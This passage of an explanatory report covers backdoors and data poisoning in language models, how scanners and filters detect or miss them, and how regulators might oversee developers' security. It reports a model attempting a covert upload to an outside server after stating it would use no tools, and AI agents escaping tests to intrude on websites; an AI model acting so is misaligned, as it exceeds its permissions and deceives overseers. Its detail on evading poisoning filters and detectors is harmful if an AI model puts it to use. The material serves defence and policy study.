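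A bill of materials is also only as reliable as the people who write it. Publishers of open models often don't disclose their training data, so that entry may be blank. The records are still worth demanding, and a provider of a high-risk system in the EU could use them as evidence that it meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Filtering training data

Buyers can't clean the data someone else used to train a model, but they can check the data they use to fine-tune it. They might filter for duplicates, odd phrases, nonsensical text, or labels that don't fit the record. Under the EU's code for the most capable models, developers should also check their training data for tampering.

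If a filter removed 90 percent of poisoned documents, it would leave 25 out of 250, well below the 100 that proved too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant ten times as many documents to get 250 past it, and 2,500 is still a tiny number on the scale of the web.

A filter's false alarms matter less for web text than for a hospital's notes. A developer with 200 million web documents could wrongly discard 1 percent of them, or 2 million, and still have plenty of text, but it could not have people read all of those documents first. The most unusual-looking hospital records may describe rare diseases, and removing them could make an assistant trained on the notes worse at recognising those diseases.

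Filters can spot gibberish easily, but a believable note with a wrong label is hard to detect. Souly and colleagues also cite a method of teaching a model a trigger using documents that never contain it, so searching the data for suspicious phrases would not detect the attack.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Microsoft's scanner examines the model instead of its data. It relies on three signs that researchers saw in models with backdoors:

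- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model tends to repeat fragments of the data that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft describes the false-alarm rate as low, but its announcement gives no figures for false alarms or detections. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best if the trigger always produces the same answer. It may miss a backdoor that produces varied output, such as insecure code.

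It may also miss triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will reveal its own trigger, using a backdoor that responds to people who seem obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The security company AISLE planted such triggers in five open models and notes, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, that they leave no fixed phrase to search for.

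Another approach is to monitor the model's internal calculations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one such detector with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that it scores a case where a backdoor is about to act higher than a normal case more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers built the models used in this test for the purpose. An attacker who knew about the detector might train a backdoor to avoid it.

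If backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms may be false, as with alarms about stolen weights. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models on a website contain a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of clean models. It would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 100. The website would need a second test before removing anything, but a hospital choosing between two similar models could use the other if the scanner flagged one.

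### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor, whose trigger is unknown. In 115 experiments with agents based on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of cases. In some of the others, the original trigger still worked but set off the behaviour planted by the defender instead of the attacker's.

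The later training removed most of the surviving backdoors, reducing the original attack's success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. The result depended on what the defender trained the model to do. Training it simply to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to mention the trigger and refuse worked in 14 of 18.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and Huang and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to erase when an attacker had planted several together. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal calculations after its behaviour had returned to normal. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the original backdoor themselves, but a hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the removal worked. Going back to an earlier copy of the model is safer if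 the vendor has one it trusts.

### Investigating after the event

Changes to a model's behaviour are harder to trace than the theft of files, where an investigator can often find out which account opened them and when. Legal 500 notes that a poisoned model's answers shift in subtle, statistical ways that are hard to tell from ordinary drift, and that the tampering may have happened months before anyone notices. It recommends including machine learning specialists in the investigation.

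An investigator can use good logs to find out who edited the training data, which model file the server loaded, what users asked, what the model answered and which tools it used. If the hash of the running model differs from the signed one, someone changed the file after the publisher signed it. If the hashes match, the investigator has to examine the training data and the publisher's own systems.

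Logs don't show why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose the triage assistant has rated 400 chest-pain cases, and 30 of the notes contain the phrase "seen at walk-in". It rated 27 of those 30 as minor, but only 37 of the other 370. An investigator could delete the phrase from the 30 notes and run them through the same copy of the model again. If the model now rates only 3 as minor, the phrase was almost certainly causing the low ratings.

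This still wouldn't prove that anyone planted the phrase. Perhaps the walk-in clinic really did see mild cases, and the model learned too much from the coincidence. The edit history of the training notes might settle the question, but only if the hospital kept earlier versions of each note. If that history shows that one account changed the ratings on dozens of these notes in two nights, poisoning is likely.

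Knowing the trigger phrase would help the investigator examine the model's internals, but might not help repair the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. It found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the change of language.

In a dispute in October 2026, the parties agreed on what a model had done but disagreed about the cause. The Canadian developer Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test, although the model had written that it would use no external tools. A sandbox blocked the attempt. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, outside researchers thought the model had probably learned the behaviour in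 training exercises that saved files to Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere's follow-up test had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted.

Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, published its raw records, which show the attempted upload. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang accepted that intention is hard to establish in such cases. To find out whether anyone meant the model to attempt the upload, an investigator would need Alibaba's training data and the history of who changed it.

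## Who checks that AI developers are secure

A hospital's vendor can compare a model file's hash with the publisher's list, but it can't inspect the publisher's data centre or read its access logs. That would require a legal right to inspect, which few AI laws give anyone. Most evidence about developers' security still comes from the developers themselves. The case for outside inspection depends partly on whether companies would protect their models well enough without it.

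### Why a developer may spend too little

The argument for compulsory standards has four premises:

1. A theft of model weights harms people outside the company as well as the company itself.
2. The company considers only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on security.
3. Nothing else, such as lawsuits or bad publicity, makes it take the other losses into account.
4. A public authority can identify measures that are worth their cost and get companies to adopt them.

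Suppose a security measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance that a model is stolen by five percentage points. A developer that would lose $500 million from the theft saves $25 million on average, so it doesn't buy the measure. But if the thief would use the model to do a further $2 billion of damage to other people, the measure saves the developer and those people a total of $125 million on average, $75 million more than it costs.

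The result depends heavily on the invented figure of $2 billion. If outsiders would lose only $300 million, the measure would save $40 million in total, and a rule requiring it would waste money. The rule would break even if outsiders would lose $500 million. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that there is little precedent for serious public harm from a private AI company's poor security, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power. Policy may therefore depend on how dangerous officials believe the models are.

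Developers could reply that a theft would also damage their reputations, and that several of them have voluntarily published security commitments. Mitch and colleagues count this in their favour, but cite former employees who described a lax attitude to security at companies that didn't want to slow down. A thief who wants a frontier model can also choose the leading developer with the weakest defences, so if one company spends $50 million on security, he may just target a rival. A standard that applies to all of them would avoid this.

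Lawsuits could in principle close the gap. The developer in the example would buy the measure if it expected to pay for more than a quarter of the outsiders' losses. But victims would have to show that the model used against them was the stolen one, which is hard if the thief runs it on his own machines. A small developer might also go bankrupt before paying.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a public authority can also choose the wrong measures or fail to enforce the right ones. Experience in other industries gives some idea of how often that happens.

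### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes (they count seven but list eight) and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Six of the regimes had clear problems.

| What the regime protects | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Health records | Organisations mostly assessed themselves. When the government began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. |
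| Defence contractors' data | Contractors vouched for their own security. Audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and other gaps, and many contractors now need an outside assessment. |
| The electricity grid | The rules were voluntary and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005. |
| Payment card data | Some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates. |
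| Chemical plants | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. Its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023. |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Approval took so long that some agencies used services without it. |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs an authority with enough staff and legal power, clear requirements, independent verification, and consequences for companies that fall short. The evidence for independent verification is the most convincing, because self-assessment failed in much the same way in health care and in defence. Self-assessment can fail even when organisations are honest. Small health care providers, for example, said they lacked the expertise to complete the risk assessments.

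The regimes usually give a company time to fix a fault, and reserve fines for serious, repeated or wilful violations. Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which regime produced the best security, because companies publish too little about how secure they are. The cases are therefore better evidence of how inspection fails than of how much it improves security.

Frontier AI developers are easier to oversee because there are few of them. The health regulator at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. An AI regulator with as many investigators could station several at every frontier developer, though it would need people with skills that the developers are also competing for.

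### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise oversight of AI developers.

| Model | Verification | Penalties | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government audits and inspections, break-in tests, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Fines, suspension of training or deployment, public disclosure | Highest security and widest coverage, but the heaviest burden |
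| Authorisation for federal use | Audits by an accredited outside assessor, regular scans for flaws | Suspension or loss of the authorisation | Lighter burden, but covers only developers that want government business |
| Industry certification | Audits by an outside assessor, with a review by an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Uses the industry's expertise, but companies can stay out and may set a low bar |
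| Self-regulation with government help | None required | None | No burden, but uneven security |

The ratings behind the last column are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers don't recommend one model for every situation. In the example above, the measure costs the developer $25 million more than it saves them, and each model has to close that gap.

Government-enforced standards would close the gap with penalties. A body in the US Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power they use in training. Those using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to show how they would withstand attacks by foreign states, and would face regular audits and government attempts to break into their systems. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those below 10²³ would register their models and certify their own compliance.

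A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the fault, such as 30 days for a critical one. If it missed the deadline, it could be fined from $100,000 for a gap in its documents to $10 million plus $5 million a day for a systemic failure. A developer that fixed each fault on time would pay no fine, however long the fault had existed before an auditor noticed it. A company could therefore put off buying a security measure until an auditor checked for it, so frequent audits matter as much as large fines.

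Under authorisation for federal use, the developer in the example would buy the measure if it expected government contracts to add more than $25 million in profit. The requirements would depend on the data the model handles. Personnel records would need protection at RAND's SL1 to SL3, and secret intelligence would need SL5. No developer is publicly known to have reached SL5, so intelligence agencies would have to wait years or accept weaker security.

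With industry certification, customers would have to value the certificate enough to make up the $25 million. Mitch and colleagues point out that the industry-run regimes for electricity and payment cards still relied on government-authorised powers, which an AI consortium would not have.

Government help lowers the cost of security for developers. Agencies could share intelligence about attackers, test a developer's defences and help vet its staff. The developer would adopt the measure voluntarily if this help brought its own cost below $25 million. One American bill follows this model. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Giant FM's *U.S. Senators Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

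### Powers that already exist

The EU comes closest to government-enforced standards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 allows it to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, easily enough to close the gap in the example.

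These powers are better suited to examining a model's behaviour than the security around it. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, but does not mention entering a developer's buildings or attacking its network to test it. The AI Office may therefore have to judge physical security mainly from documents, including outside reviews commissioned by signatories of the EU's code of practice.

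The US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Auditors will check each developer against that developer's own framework, so developers that promise less will pass more easily. Auditors could use RAND's 262 controls for SL3 as a common checklist, but it would be binding only if the state adopted it.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer promises the $50 million measure in its framework but never implements it. It saves $50 million, expects to lose $25 million more from theft, and pays a $1 million fine if the state catches it. Even after the fine, it is $24 million better off, unless a court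 counts several violations or customers leave because of the publicity.

California's law, SB 53, also has a different purpose, which is to produce evidence that can inform later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence dilemma governments face. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may come to harm. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, and gives public bodies power to check the companies' claims.

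This is a sensible way to start, but it works only if the evidence reaches the government. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report harmless thefts, so officials may hear nothing about the security failures they most need to study. The Carnegie report says California will have to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate developers.

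Federal measures are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the final order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A classified test of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the order's framework covers it, but the test does not measure how easily someone could steal the model.

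The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It falls between industry certification and self-regulation because companies accept an outside check but lose no certificate or contract if they fail it.

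### Proposals in Congress, Australia and California

The bill most relevant to stolen weights is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours of unauthorised access to weights, even if nobody is hurt. If that is right, the bill would cover thefts that harm nobody, which the three state laws leave out.

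In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audit the measures that protect model weights (Cybersecurity Dive). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The centre's guidelines would remain voluntary.

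The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 18 September, would make reviews compulsory. According to Mills, developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like the executive order, this would measure a model's danger rather than the developer's security, so a model could pass the review and still be easy to steal.

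Senators have discussed a more flexible approach in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). It was not clear what would count as reasonable. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release, but senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam, and Trump had suggested in September that he saw no need for new rules.

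One dispute is over whether a federal law should replace state laws. The June draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If the federal audits were weaker than those in Illinois, developers could face less scrutiny than without the new law. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. They also want the government rather than companies to write the standards.

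Australia's plan is closer to RAND's first model. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies that operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
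- allow independent evaluation of the models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Requiring companies to maintain controls goes further than the American state laws, which require companies to describe them. But the government has not yet said which companies the law will cover, how quickly they must report, how large the penalties will be or when the law will take effect. It is also unclear whether the evaluators would examine security or only the models' behaviour.

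The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. On the day of the announcement, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider compulsory reporting, within a set time, of cyber incidents caused by agents. Such incidents might not count as data breaches under existing rules.

California published its own recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November. They cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026). If the legislature adopts binding security standards, California will set requirements that developers must meet instead of checking what they promise.

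Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. It would also station independent examiners at developers, as banking and nuclear regulators do. These examiners would be harder to mislead than annual visitors because they would see everyday work as well as prepared tours. Over the years, though, they might start to see problems the way the company does.

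### The burden on smaller companies

A $50 million security measure would take 0.25 percent of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $50 million. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules for American defence contractors deter many small firms from bidding. Large developers could therefore benefit from strict rules that keep out competitors. OpenAI has lobbied Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company that already pays for good security also has reason to want its competitors to do the same, so the lobbying doesn't show that OpenAI wants to exclude smaller rivals.

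The usual reply is that only developers of the most capable models should face the strictest duties. But the thresholds have to pick out the right developers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Under the illustrative thresholds in the RAND report, the developer of a similar model would face yearly audits, even though anyone can now download much better models. A revenue threshold, like the one in the state laws, can exempt a start-up that has a very capable model. Government help with testing and staff vetting would suit such a company better than an exemption.

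Some basic security measures are also cheap. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that large AI companies failed to take ordinary precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. Because of poor monitoring, the companies didn't detect most of the resulting intrusions until long afterwards. These intrusions were carried out by AI agents that had escaped their tests, but a developer that fails to notice its own agents attacking other websites might well miss a careful thief breaking into its systems too.

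Critics also worry that strict rules would slow American developers and help competitors in China. The rules would slow a developer that had to rebuild its research network. But weak security can also lose a country its lead, because a rival state that can steal a model's weights doesn't need to overtake the model's developer.

### Compliance on paper

A company that focuses on passing an audit may neglect threats that are not on the auditor's list. Mitch and colleagues quote a security expert who called this a "check-the-box" exercise. The payment card scanners show that an insecure company can pass even a technical check.

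Auditors can test a developer's security as well as review its documents. For example, an audit team could use an ordinary employee's account to try to copy a decoy file the same size as the model weights, rather than only asking whether the developer has a policy on access to them. A successful copy would be strong evidence of a weakness, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the weights are safe.

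The more often auditors miss a violation, the larger the fine has to be. If they discover the missing $50 million measure only half the time, the fine must exceed $50 million for the expected fine to exceed the developer's $25 million gap. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines, perhaps at 2 percent of annual revenue, which would keep the fine below $50 million for any developer with less than $2.5 billion in revenue. For those developers, a regulator's power to halt training would matter more than its fines.

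Auditors also need independence from the companies they assess. In two of RAND's models, an outside firm would audit the developer. If the developer also pays that firm and can replace it, the firm has a reason to be lenient. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the *FRONTIER Act* would have the GAO report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent. The pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge between developers and regulators, but regulators may need rules on how soon inspectors can join a company they inspected.

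### Disclosures that help attackers

Developers have a good reason not to publish a full audit report, but they have less reason to withhold it from a regulator, which needs to know about security flaws before it can order developers to fix them.

A law could give the regulator the full report and the public only the standard the developer met, which systems the auditor tested, and when. In RAND's first model, the regulator would publish an annual summary of common weaknesses without naming the companies. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act in the United States would also protect classified and security-relevant information, according to Rep. Moran's office.

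Companies may also fear that a regulator will punish them for what they report. Australia is considering limited-use protections, which restrict how the government can use information a company volunteers in enforcement against it. These protections could encourage developers to report early, but if they were too broad, a negligent developer could protect itself by confessing. They should therefore cover the report but not the underlying conduct, so that a regulator can still act on evidence it finds in other ways.

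A regulator that stores developers' security plans also becomes a target. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that intruders had stolen records, many of them from background checks, on more than 20 million people. A regulator could leave the most detailed plans on the developer's premises and send inspectors to read them there.

### Government access as a new risk

Giving inspectors access can make theft easier. Suppose the government requires the $50 million measure but also keeps a copy of the weights for testing, and the extra copy raises the chance of theft by two percentage points. The net reduction is then three points instead of five, and the total saving falls from $125 million to $75 million. The rule is still worthwhile, but it would cost more than it saved if the extra copy raised the chance of theft by more than three points.

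An inspector can check how well a developer guards its model weights without having a copy of them, by examining access lists, questioning staff and trying to break in. Testing a dangerous model does require access to it, but officials can query it on the developer's premises through a restricted interface that records what they do. A law that requires "full access" should specify whether officials may only query the model or may also hold its files.

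Officials could also misuse their powers. The NSA protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, so it might want to use the models it reviews. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports concerns that developers may know little about the classified threshold for covered models, and that a few individuals may make the important decisions.

Published standards and a right of appeal would limit this discretion. In the Senate talks, negotiators discussed letting companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. Judges could review secret evidence in private, and a law could let the government briefly suspend a model before the hearing if it believed the danger was immediate. A purely voluntary system doesn't remove the risk of arbitrary action. For example, the government used export controls against Anthropic in June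 2026, when no AI security statute set out what it could demand.
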